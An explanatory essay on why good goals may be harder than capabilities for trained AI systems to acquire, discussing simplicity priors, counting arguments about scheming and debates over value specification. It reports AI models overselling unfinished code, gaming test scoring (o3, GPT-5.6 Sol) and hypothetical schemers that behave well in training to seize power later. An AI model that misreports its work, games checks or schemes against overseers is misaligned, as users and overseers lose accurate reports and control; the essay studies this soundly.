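# Why some goals are easier for learned systems to acquire than others

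## What is being compared, and what "easier" means

A modern AI system acquires both its abilities and its aims through training, rather than having engineers write them in by hand. Many people in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give systems good aims, think training produces competence more readily than good aims. Others think the opposite, or see no general difference. The answer affects how dangerous very capable systems would be and how much effort developers should spend on aims rather than abilities.

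A developer might want to teach the same model to write working code and to be honest when its code fails. The first is a skill, while the second is part of good character, which current systems sometimes lack. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 transcripts of real coding work. One behaviour it measured was "overselling", which includes declaring an unfinished task done, overstating certainty and concealing an error that persists. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from the public dataset it used.

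### How training works

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that together turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how such a network learns from data rather than from hand-written instructions. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights.

The size of the mistakes is the loss, and training pushes this number down. In the first stage, pretraining, the loss on each token (a word or part of one) is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 1 bit; nine tenths costs about 0.15 bits. The algorithm, gradient descent, works out for every weight w which way a tiny change would lower the average loss L, and takes a small step of size η in that direction:

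w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text. Later, shorter training stages shape the model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-word training on a smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

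The score can come from people. Annotators pick the better of two candidate answers, and developers train a second network on those choices. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the role of this reward model, which predicts human preference and scores any text with a single number. Another AI system can also rate the answers. For mathematics and code, developers often check the result directly, for example by running a program against a set of tests.

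So the model usually learns the two lessons from different kinds of feedback. A test suite grades the code, while the grade for the model's account of the code depends on the judgment of a person who may not have run it. Rogero (2026) stresses in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that passing tests is only a proxy for working code, and user ratings are only a proxy for helpful conversation. Joe Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

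In this procedure, the developer chooses texts, raters and scoring rules, and gradient descent finds weights that do well by them. A goal is a pattern in what those weights then do, and no one enters it directly. Raters grade answers, not the internal states behind them. Even the fine-tuning data do not determine which goal a system acquires. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models read synthetic documents about their "Model Spec", a developer's statement of how a model should behave. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the spec they had read about.

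Observers therefore infer goals from behaviour, and behaviour in one kind of situation is rarely enough to identify them. Suppose that reviewers rerun every program during training. A model disposed to report all failures and a model disposed to report only failures that someone will check would earn the same reward. The second model has a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but departs from it elsewhere, in this case when nobody reruns the code.

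### Capability, goal and alignment

Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it to do that thing, or when it has a motive to do it. A goal is what a system's choices tend to bring about across situations, including situations unlike its training, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. Alignment is how well a system's goals match those that its developers, or people at large, would endorse.

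Common usage is looser, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Alignment and capabilities* objects that the line between the two is fuzzy. If alignment means doing what the user intends, then a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and more aligned. The definitions above remove most of that overlap. Under them, a model that writes broken code because it lacks skill falls short in capability, while a model that says the code works when it is able to tell that it doesn't falls short in alignment. Some overlap remains because a model needs enough skill to find a bug before it can report it. Transluce's category of overselling ranges from overconfidence to concealment, so its 1.8% figure may well include both kinds of shortfall.

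Knowing what people value is also easy to confuse with being motivated by it. Early examples of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, looked like ignorance. For example, a boat-racing program that circled to collect points had no concept of what the race was for. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes cases that did not look like ignorance, in which OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring on some coding tasks. When evaluators asked o3 after one such plan whether it adhered to the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, o3 planned to game the score in about 80% of runs, and the rate was still 80% over 20 runs in which it was asked not to cheat.

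METR had chosen tasks where the behaviour was common. Across its broader suite the rate was 0.7% of runs, and on some tasks o3 consistently judged its own conduct to be what the user wanted. METR also allows that a model may treat a test as a game in which odd solutions count. But ignorance of what the user wanted cannot explain the ten answers. The behaviour has also persisted in newer models. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

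Knowledge of human values is thus a capability, and a model trained on a large share of human writing has plenty of it. Researchers who dispute whether goodness is hard to train mostly disagree about whether that knowledge governs what the system does.

### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies this claim to training and argues that great skill at reasoning from ends to means does not guarantee that a system has any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On this view, a system that writes excellent code may or may not admit to the bugs in it.

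The thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, though people often read more into it. A training process can still produce some possible minds far more often than others. The thesis doesn't address whether gradient descent on human text, ratings and test results tends to produce honest programmers or dishonest ones.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis also tend to make claims about which values are likely to accompany intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the stock scenario of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that the two evolved together in living things, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be right about organisms, but it is evidence about what evolution tends to produce.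 It doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, or show which values a quite different process would produce in a competent system.

### Five senses of "easier"

Claims that one lesson is easier than another run together at least five different measurements.

| Sense of "easier" | What one would measure | How code could be easier than honesty |
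|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples | Examples needed to reach a set standard | Good code takes fewer demonstrations than honest reporting |
| Less computation | Chip time needed to reach it | Good code takes less training time |
| Less precision from the trainer | How much error the data and scoring can contain before the lesson fails | Faulty tests still produce a decent programmer; faulty ratings produce a flatterer |
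| Better survival in new situations | Behaviour on tasks unlike the training | In an unfamiliar project the model codes well and hides its failures |
| Better survival of later training | What remains after training on something else | After further training the skill is intact and the candour has gone |

By the first two measures, honesty could turn out to be easy to acquire. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models, and it rates post-training as only moderately intensive in computation, though very intensive in human labour. The 1,000-example result concerned skills, but it suggests that anything taught late in training can be easy to learn once pretraining has supplied what it builds on, and a base model already has the concept of a false report. There is also direct evidence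 that this sort of honesty responds to training. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.8 as much less prone than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported, though this is a developer's assessment of its own product and does not include how much training the improvement took. Anthropic also observed that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. It judged the effects on behaviour modest, but one would expect such reasoning in a model whose honesty depended on being checked.

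The case for a difference looks most intuitive when it rests on precision. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an August 2026 post from the AI company Goodfire, imagines a developer who means to train a model on weather records but feeds it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model recites weather data less well than the developer hoped, but it still gains knowledge. A comparable mistake in training for honesty, such as using raters who prefer confident summaries, teaches the model to oversell. The post uses invented cases, not experiments, so it shows how the difference could arise but not how large it is.

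The best-known version of the claim is that capabilities generalise to new situations better than alignment does. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Readers have taken it to mean either that skills work in a wider range of settings than traits like honesty do, or that training on human feedback will in practice produce general skill but only a shallow imitation of good values. The second reading could be true even if real honesty, once acquired, generalised perfectly well.

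Experiments so far have had mixed results. Rogero cites work at Anthropic in which training on human feedback removed bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared models trained on documents about aligned AI with models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two differed on tests that resembled the documents, but the gap closed as the tests became less similar to them. OpenAI presents these as early negative results for one approach. Li and colleagues, who combined similar training on documents with fine-tuning, report a substantial reduction in misaligned behaviour on agent tasks, so the method may matter a good deal.

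*Selective Generalization* reports a consistent tradeoff in later training, where training for new capabilities erodes alignment, and finds that mixing alignment data into the new material is not enough to prevent this. It builds on the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model only on insecure code can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. The programming model might therefore lose its honesty through more practice at programming.

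These measures can disagree. For example, a thousand dialogues might be enough to make a model honest about its failures, but another month of training on coding tasks might undo this. Honesty would then be easy to acquire as measured by the number of examples needed, but hard as measured by whether it lasts through further training.

### The question as Rogero put it

In October 2025 Rogero published *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of posts that breaks the case for pessimism about current AI development into separate claims. The first is that "good" is a smaller target than "smart". The second, which he considers much more relevant, is that goodness is harder to achieve than competence in practice. One reason he gives is algorithmic complexity, meaning that human values take longer to describe than the core of general competence. The other is that competence is an attractor state,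 which many kinds of training lead towards, and human values are not. He is unsure which reason would matter more, but he thinks both make goodness harder to achieve. By "harder" he means slower progress for the resources spent, which combines several of the five senses of "easier".

Which reason is right matters in practice. If the obstacle is length of description, a developer could look for a good goal with a short description, but that alone would not help if training does not lead towards good goals.

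Other writers offer two further explanations. The feedback explanation is that skills are tested against the world at almost every step, since bad code breaks, while values are tested only by human judgement. The training-share explanation is that developers train values late and in small amounts, after most of the system has formed.

Some researchers deny that there is a difference to explain. *Dialogue* is a written exchange on whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", meaning a concept that very different learners would each arrive at on their own. One participant now thinks alignment is "much much easier" than he had supposed. His opponent replies that neither humans nor language models have yet found any such concept, and that human morals fail massively outside ordinary experience.

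## How the length of a goal's description affects learning

Rogero's first reason for thinking that goodness is harder to achieve than competence is that human values take longer to describe. For this to explain the difference, we need a way to measure length and a reason why longer descriptions would be harder for a system to learn.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. Given a fixed general-purpose programming language, the complexity K(x) of an object x is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million repetitions of "AB" have a small K, because the program needs only the two letters and a count. A million random letters almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

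A learner with a simplicity prior starts by giving each hypothesis h a weight that halves with every extra bit:

P(h) ∝ 2^(−K(h))

The exponent comes from a thought experiment in which a coin flip determines each bit of a program. The probability of getting a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), so the probability of getting the shortest program for h is 2^(−K(h)).

Now take two rival goals, A and B, where A's description is 20 bits shorter. Bayes' rule gives their odds after some data D:

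P(A|D) / P(B|D) = 2^(K(B) − K(A)) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

Before any data, A is 2^20 (about a million) times more likely than B. Suppose each data point is a yes/no answer that B predicts with certainty and A gives a probability of one half. Each one halves A's lead, so twenty cancel it. (If A rules the answer out, one reliable data point is enough.) But no amount of data that both goals predict equally well will change the odds. The two programming models described earlier, one honest throughout and one honest only when checked, would both be honest on programs that reviewers rerun, so even ten million of those programs would leave the odds unchanged.

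### Why values look like the smaller target

The orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal without ranking them, and Rogero uses description length to supply a ranking. He argues that producing one specific complicated thing takes more optimisation than producing one specific simple thing. (Getting something complicated is easy if any complicated thing will do.) He then compares two lengths. The kind of intelligence that steers the future towards an outcome has a short general form: search the possible actions, find the one with the highest expected value of some function X, and take it. In symbols,

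a* = argmax over a of E[X | a]

By contrast, his own values seem to him a jumble of overlapping drives that often conflict. Reflection might tidy them up, but he would be very surprised if they fitted into a few pages. He therefore thinks "good" is a smaller target than "smart", and he expects the same of any substitute worth aiming at, such as obedience or corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown).

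The claim about values comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and is much older than Rogero's posts. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so an AI system with a random goal is very unlikely to pursue them. Arbital's *Complexity of value* uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) also cites Frankena's *Ethics*. According to Arbital, nobody could encode the list in one page of Python, because it has many items and many of the terms seem to lack a simple definition that would separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones. Arbital also contrasts values with epistemic reasoning, which is working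 out what is true, and claims that values have no central core.

A second thesis, alongside complexity, is that value is fragile, meaning that a future that leaves out part of what people care about could lose most of its worth. The wiki's examples are a world that contains no deliberate evil but is a dull loss, and one in which a badly built system has turned people into blobs of perpetual orgasm. Complexity determines how many bits the description needs, and fragility implies that nearly all of those bits matter. If value were complex but robust, a system that learned nine tenths of the description might do almost as well as one that learned all of it.

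Arbital concedes that nobody can settle the complexity thesis without a worked-out account of what makes something valuable. Also, no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K), so the long record of failed attempts to condense ethics is some evidence against a short description but can't rule one out.

Suppose, however, that the thesis is right and that human values take 10,000 bits to specify. A learner that starts with no information about them must choose among 2^10,000 candidates. A yes/no judgement can at best halve the number remaining, so trainers need at least 10,000 judgements, even if each one splits the candidates evenly. If raters give the wrong answer a tenth of the time, each judgement provides at most about 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum rises to nearly 19,000.

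These numbers are fairly small. Ten thousand bits make 1,250 bytes, or roughly 200 words of plain text. Five pages, at 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, come to 120,000 bits. Two hundred people who each made 120 judgements a day could supply that many in a five-day week, but only if every judgement gave a full bit of information. Ordinary requests, such as fixing a function or summarising an email, barely narrow down the candidate goals, because very different goals can lead a system to give the same helpful answer. So the length of the description seems less of an obstacle than finding cases where the candidate goals would lead to different answers.

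### Which lengths to compare

K(x) depends on the choice of language. A translator from one language to another is itself a program, of some length c, so the two values of K differ by at most c for every x:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

The constant c, the length of a translator between two description languages, hardly matters for very long objects. It may matter a great deal when comparing two goals, because a translator can run to thousands of bits, and a goal that is 20 bits shorter than another in one language can be longer in a different one. A language with a built-in command for "what this person would want on reflection" would give benevolence a short description. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a short description implies a high probability only if the language already assigns short codes to likely hypotheses, in which case "simple"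 just means "likely". For a neural network, the relevant language would be whatever its architecture and earlier training make easy to express. The number of bits needed to describe a goal x given the network's other knowledge y, K(x|y), may therefore be far smaller than K(x), the number needed without that knowledge.

The short core of intelligence is very different from a working mind. The search formula assumes a way to predict the result of each action, and checking every action is infeasible outside very simple environments. Real systems use billions of learned weights instead. Rogero grants this, and lists as a possible objection that competence in practice may compress less well than human values. Ten billion weights at 16 bits each come to 160 billion bits, against 120,000 for five pages of ethics. That comparison overstates the complexity of competence, because many of the bits in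 the weights will be redundant or will store facts. But Rogero's comparison overstates the relative complexity of values if he measures competence by its core and values by the finished product. People acquire their values from limited inherited wiring plus experience, and what produces those values may be much shorter to describe than the values themselves. In chess, the program AlphaZero similarly learned intricate judgements of board positions from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

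A system counts as competent whatever the X in the formula is, but as good only for a narrow range of X. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post by noting that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". It is nearly true by definition that goodness needs some bits on top of competence, because systems that are both competent and good are a subset of competent systems. The same is true of competent systems that love chess. But the number of extra bits could be small, and any other definite goal needs extra bits too. Even someone who wanted a machine to maximise paperclips would have to decide whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper.

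### Aimed and unaimed shots

The philosopher Will MacAskill rejects the argument that AI developers will probably fail to instill the goals they want because those goals are a small fraction of all possible goals. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but this is little evidence about his chances when he aims. Developers do aim for particular goals, so the traits of most possible goals don't establish which goals training will produce.

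Rogero replies to MacAskill that one can still predict failure when a goal is far beyond the reach of the available methods. He accepts that one can't tell from compressibility which goal will emerge, but says one can use it to rule out many goals and judge how much sophistication it takes to instil one deliberately. He sees two ways to do that. Developers could write human values into the system explicitly, but philosophers have tried to spell those values out for millennia with modest progress. Or they could give the system a motive to work out the values for itself, which requires a training target that reliably produces this motive. Rogero thinks no developer has such a target. He thinks human behaviour won't work as one because it is the confused product of the drives that the system ought to disentangle.

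The two positions are more compatible than they sound. In the odds formula, MacAskill points to the factor that the data contribute, and Rogero insists that this factor must be big enough to outweigh the prior. MacAskill's objection seems decisive against any argument from the size of the target alone, but Rogero is right that the size still determines how strong the evidence from the data must be. The musket analogy, however, assumes what it needs to show, because whether current training resembles a musket depends on how much information about values the data carry and what the learner does with it. Length also matters much less on the second route, since an instruction to find out what people value can be far shorter than a description of what they value. Rogero objects that nobody knows how to train for that route, which would be a problem however short the instruction was.

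### The dispute over counting goals

*Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses a related argument based on the number of possible goals rather than the length of their descriptions. The report is about "schemers", systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-range goal and earn the same reward. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

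Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, in which the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will memorise their training data rather than generalise. Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that only memorise can do anything on new inputs. By the parody's logic, there are "more" memorisers, so training should produce them. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which allows about 10^430,100,828 different functions. The network learned to add even though some 10^430,096,561 of these functions fit the training problems perfectly and nearly all of those are useless on new problems.

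Bad solutions exist and are easy to find if someone looks for them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data and obtained models with near-perfect training scores that did no better than chance on test data. Ordinary training still finds good solutions. Belrose and Pope conclude that the error is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. They reject this principle and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

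Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected in a comment on the post that it counted the wrong things. His example is a set of points on a straight line. Countless programs implement that line, because one can take the shortest and pad it with irrelevant material, so it is a mistake to count only one way to learn the line and many ways to memorise the points. Another commenter gave the example of a network with a megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. A lookup table that fills half of it leaves 4 million bits free, so 2^4,000,000 versions of the network contain that table. A simple algorithm of one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 versions contain it. In general, a program of K bits in a memory of N bits leaves 2^(N−K) ways to fill the rest, which is a share of 2^(−K) of all possible contents. Counting programs thus leads back to the simplicity prior and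 to the prediction that networks will generalise.

Hubinger appears to be right that, mathematically, the addition example refutes counts of functions but not all counts. It is less clear how far this supports the argument that deception is likely in neural networks. One of the post's authors replied that nothing justifies applying results about idealised computers to neural networks, and Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in them. Nor did any participant establish how long the descriptions of the rival goals are in the network's own terms or how well the data separate those goals, and a corrected count needs both.

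Byrnes argues that a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever it ultimately wants, so every goal fits the data, and the data never cancel any goal's initial advantage. This is the strongest link between counting arguments and danger, but it assumes a system that already plans far ahead and understands that it is in training. Simpler systems are easier to correct. A commenter on the same post cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a game-playing program trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Byrnes accepts that scheming is well beyond such programs and isn't sure how well his argument describes current language models.

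*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position, which it illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line across a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is one third if the chord is chosen by picking two random endpoints on the circle, one half if by picking a random point along a radius, and one quarter if by picking a random midpoint anywhere in the disc. Likewise, the share of goals that are friendly depends on how one divides up the space of possible minds. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any division not designed to favour them. The author replied that most possible genomes for a creature as clever as a mouse would presumably produce something without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author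 still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they get from how developers actually train systems, which seems fair.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version. He prefers what he calls a hazy counting argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and so the possibility deserves real weight, though he admits that it is "not especially principled". He is even more doubtful about arguments from simplicity, which he finds weak. Some writers infer that training will favour schemers because a schemer is free to have a very short goal. In response to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith welcomed attempts to debunk the theory and named empirical work as the most promising source of evidence.

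### Whether networks favour simple functions

Everything so far assumes that training a neural network resembles learning with a simplicity prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this on a problem small enough to examine in detail. Their networks, ten layers deep and 40 units wide, learned rules that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings and therefore 2^128 possible rules, about 3 × 10^38. K is uncomputable, so the researchers estimated it by applying a Lempel-Ziv measure to each rule's list of 128 answers. This measure is based on the same idea as common file compression.

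Researchers first gave untrained networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule each network computed. The probability of a given rule fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the rule's complexity. The number of rules with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two trends cancel, and the networks were about as likely to compute a rule of low complexity as one of high complexity. By contrast, a rule picked uniformly at random from the full list would almost always be complex.

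The researchers then weakened the bias to test whether it was responsible for good generalisation. In networks with one type of unit, they could do this by increasing the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8. They trained both versions on 64 of the strings until neither made any mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple target rules, but both versions did badly on very complex ones. The weakened networks still made the simplest rules about 10^25 times more likely than the average rule, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex rules. Networks also performed worse on two standard sets of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, as the spread of their initial weights increased.

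Mingard and colleagues varied the bias directly, so their results are good evidence that a preference for simple functions helps explain why networks generalise at all. The results are also a direct answer to the parody about memorisers. It is less certain how well they apply to large language models, because the experiments used small classifiers and the researchers suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training algorithm introduces.

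A simple goal can also produce a complicated function. In these experiments a function is a complete table of answers, and even a goal with a short description can generate a table with little visible pattern. "Win at chess" is brief, but a file compressor would find little pattern in a grandmaster's replies to a million positions. The true K of perfect play is small, since a short program could in principle search every continuation. But the compression measure would miss this, and no network of realistic depth could carry out the search. A bias towards compressible tables might therefore favour shallow habits over a compact goal that takes long computation to pursue. Belrose and Pope argue on similar grounds that scheming is unlikely. They say networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour in response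 to subtle signs that it could succeed. Byrnes replies that anyone who worries about very capable systems has already assumed that training overcame the bias against long-range planning.

A preference for simple goals can also lead a model to learn something the trainer didn't intend. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features of the training data, and will fail when conditions change. Its remedy starts with a deliberately small network, which helps to detect these shortcuts. "Sound confident" could be such a shortcut if raters like confident summaries, because it is easier to specify than "be accurate about what you know". But in the case of the two programming models, the proxy goal is longer than "report every failure", because it needs a condition about who is checking. A preference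 for short descriptions would therefore favour the honest model.

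## Whether knowing human values makes them cheap to instil

K(x) measures how much someone must specify for a learner that starts with nothing. Developers never fine-tune such a learner. By the time they begin to shape a language model's conduct, it has already read a large share of what people have written, including what they admire, forgive and regret. The more relevant quantity is the conditional description length K(V|W), the number of bits it takes to specify the values V to a system that already has a world model W, its learned picture of how things work and how people behave. With c standing for a small constant,

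K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + c

If W already contains a description of V, K(V|W) can be tiny even when K(V) is enormous, because pretraining has supplied most of the bits. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a part of Carlsmith's report on schemers, describes a measure Hubinger uses, which is the length of the program that would result from rewriting a network's algorithm in a language like Python. When a pretrained network acquires a goal, this measure double-counts information already in the network.

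### A pointer of twenty bits

Suppose a model has learned a million concepts, one of which is "what is good". If we number the concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, and twenty well-chosen yes/no answers could in principle supply those bits. If the values take 10,000 bits to specify without these concepts, a learner that lacks them would need at least 10,000 answers. Even a goal made of fifty concepts, one for each item on a long list of good things, would need only 1,000 bits plus a rule for combining them.

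Some evidence suggests that trained models contain handles of this kind. Work on emergent misalignment tends to find that one direction, or a few, in a network's internal activity controls whether it behaves badly across many subjects. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* took this as a sign that values themselves are simple. Another replied that the same models probably have only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. The number has meaning only in combination with the rest of the network. So the finding is evidence that K(V|W) is small, but it gives no reason to lower estimates of K(V).

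The hopeful conclusion is that values should be no harder to teach a model than anything else it has partly learned. In the comments on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, one writer asks why good pointers to values should be harder to get than pointers to much more complicated real-world tasks. The writer argues that the best way to get a pointer to something you can only partly specify is often to train on another task that includes it, then specialise. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning does this, and it works well for skills.

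But the million concepts also include "what the raters will approve", which also takes 20 bits to pick out, so the simplicity prior gives the two goals odds of 2^(20−20), or 1 to 1. Ratings alone can't favour goodness, because "what the raters will approve" fits every rating by definition, including the mistaken ones. A real network won't give all its concepts codes of equal length, so knowing that both goals have short codes doesn't tell us which to expect. If approval took 15 bits and goodness 20, approval would start out 32 times more likely, and if the lengths were swapped, goodness would have that lead.

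A capable system might even notice the ambiguity and resolve it the wrong way. Soares recalls Yudkowsky describing a system that tests whether its objective is what people value or what they rate highly. It constructs an example that only looks good, and when the raters score it highly, the system concludes that its objective is high ratings.

### Barnett's argument

The best-known dispute over how much a model's knowledge of human values matters began in October 2023. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* claimed that GPT-4 should have made the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more optimistic. The institute's older writing often features machines that follow a flawed instruction to the letter, whereas GPT-4 generally did what people meant. In one of Yudkowsky's older stories, for example, a person wishes for his mother to be further from the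 centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron until the room floods, and called it pretty realistic as fictional AI goes.

Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them. A system that understands them might still lie about them or stay silent. Specifying them requires a function that people can consult and that gives the value of an outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person would. He thinks GPT-4 was well on the way to providing this, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer. Getting a system to care about that function is a further problem, and Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared. He argues that the institute had expected both specifying and caring to be hard, so progress on specifying should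 have counted as good news.

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He had always considered prediction straightforward in theory and shaping preferences hard. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters when shaping a system's preferences, because it is harder and more dangerous to instil something intricate than a single bit.

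A commenter then restated the dispute in terms of bits. On a caricature of Yudkowsky's view, values are a small target that nobody hits by chance. On a caricature of Barnett's, the message needed to specify them has become very short, because a program can now say "call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that the stranger would be slower than the system and would lack the context for its decisions, while a language model built into the system could share its whole train of thought. That reply seems fair about the quality of the advice, but good advice doesn't guarantee that the system will act on it.

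Barnett has a good case about the history. He quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and the institute's 2017 technical agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form. But the same agenda also supports Yudkowsky. It warns that even if a system is clever enough to work out the intended goals, its designers must still build it to pursue them, and compares this to people who learn what sex evolved for and still use contraceptives. Soares has long held that pointing a powerful system at any goal at all is much harder than choosing the goal.

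Part of the confusion comes from the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care", the theme of an essay by their colleague Rob Bensinger. As Barnett reads it, the genie cares a great deal about the objective its programmers gave it, but not about what they meant. Bensinger's argument depends on programmers having to give the system its goal while it is still too weak to understand a phrase like "be friendly". A later version would understand the phrase perfectly, but by then it would have another goal and no reason to change it.

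Language models have reversed that order. They had a serviceable grasp of human morality well before superintelligence, so developers can use W when they instil V. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early, and that this updated some of their models of AI. The update is large for the description-length argument because it replaces K(V) with K(V|W).

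The reversal doesn't determine which concept ends up guiding the system's behaviour. One commenter in the thread wrote that what matters is the objective's relative complexity given the world model, and that the open question is which of the goals that do well in training is simplest to point to. GPT-4's good answers to moral questions can't settle this, because a model whose goal was goodness and one whose goal was approval would usually give the same answers. METR's later findings about o3 are more informative. The model correctly told its evaluators that a plan it had made went against the user's intention, which is the kind of question Barnett had in mind. Even a few such cases show that a model's conduct can conflict with its judgement.

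Pessimists also need evidence. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them, and what we would observe differently if it did hold them. Vojta Kovarik, who is nearer to Yudkowsky's view, conceded that current models do care about people's preferences. He worried about whether powerful systems would care robustly, with no competing aims, correct generalisation, and stability under much stronger optimisation. One thing that would shift his view is a model that resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its rules) without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. That standard is more useful than "really caring" because one can test it. A further claim, that acquiring half of human values does not lead a system to acquire the other half, concerns how training moves a system from one goal to another.

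The two camps also disagree about how good the specification has to be. Soares thinks the hard part is to single out concepts that remain worth pursuing when a very powerful system optimises for them, and that a model can give sound advice on everyday dilemmas without doing this. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than ordinary human judgement, and says that doing so is inconsistent with the older essays. If Soares is right, a model's everyday concept of "good" may only approximate the concept worth pursuing, and 20 bits would pick out the approximation.

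### Values about things nobody sees

The numbered list analogy assumes that the right item is on the list. John Wentworth named a difficulty with this assumption in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI might show someone pictures from two possible worlds and ask which is better. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The pictures don't make this apparent, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would prefer the one without the genocide.

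People's values concern latent variables, things they believe in or infer but don't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is suffering or a friend is sincere. If z stands for the true state of those things and o for what a rater sees, the person cares about U(z), while the rating can only reflect an estimate:

rating = E[U(z) | o]

A system that learns to maximise the rating can succeed by improving z (in the coding example, whether the program works) or by improving o (the model's summary of it). *The Pointers Problem Distilled* describes the likely result as a system for which suffering is acceptable as long as no human can see it.

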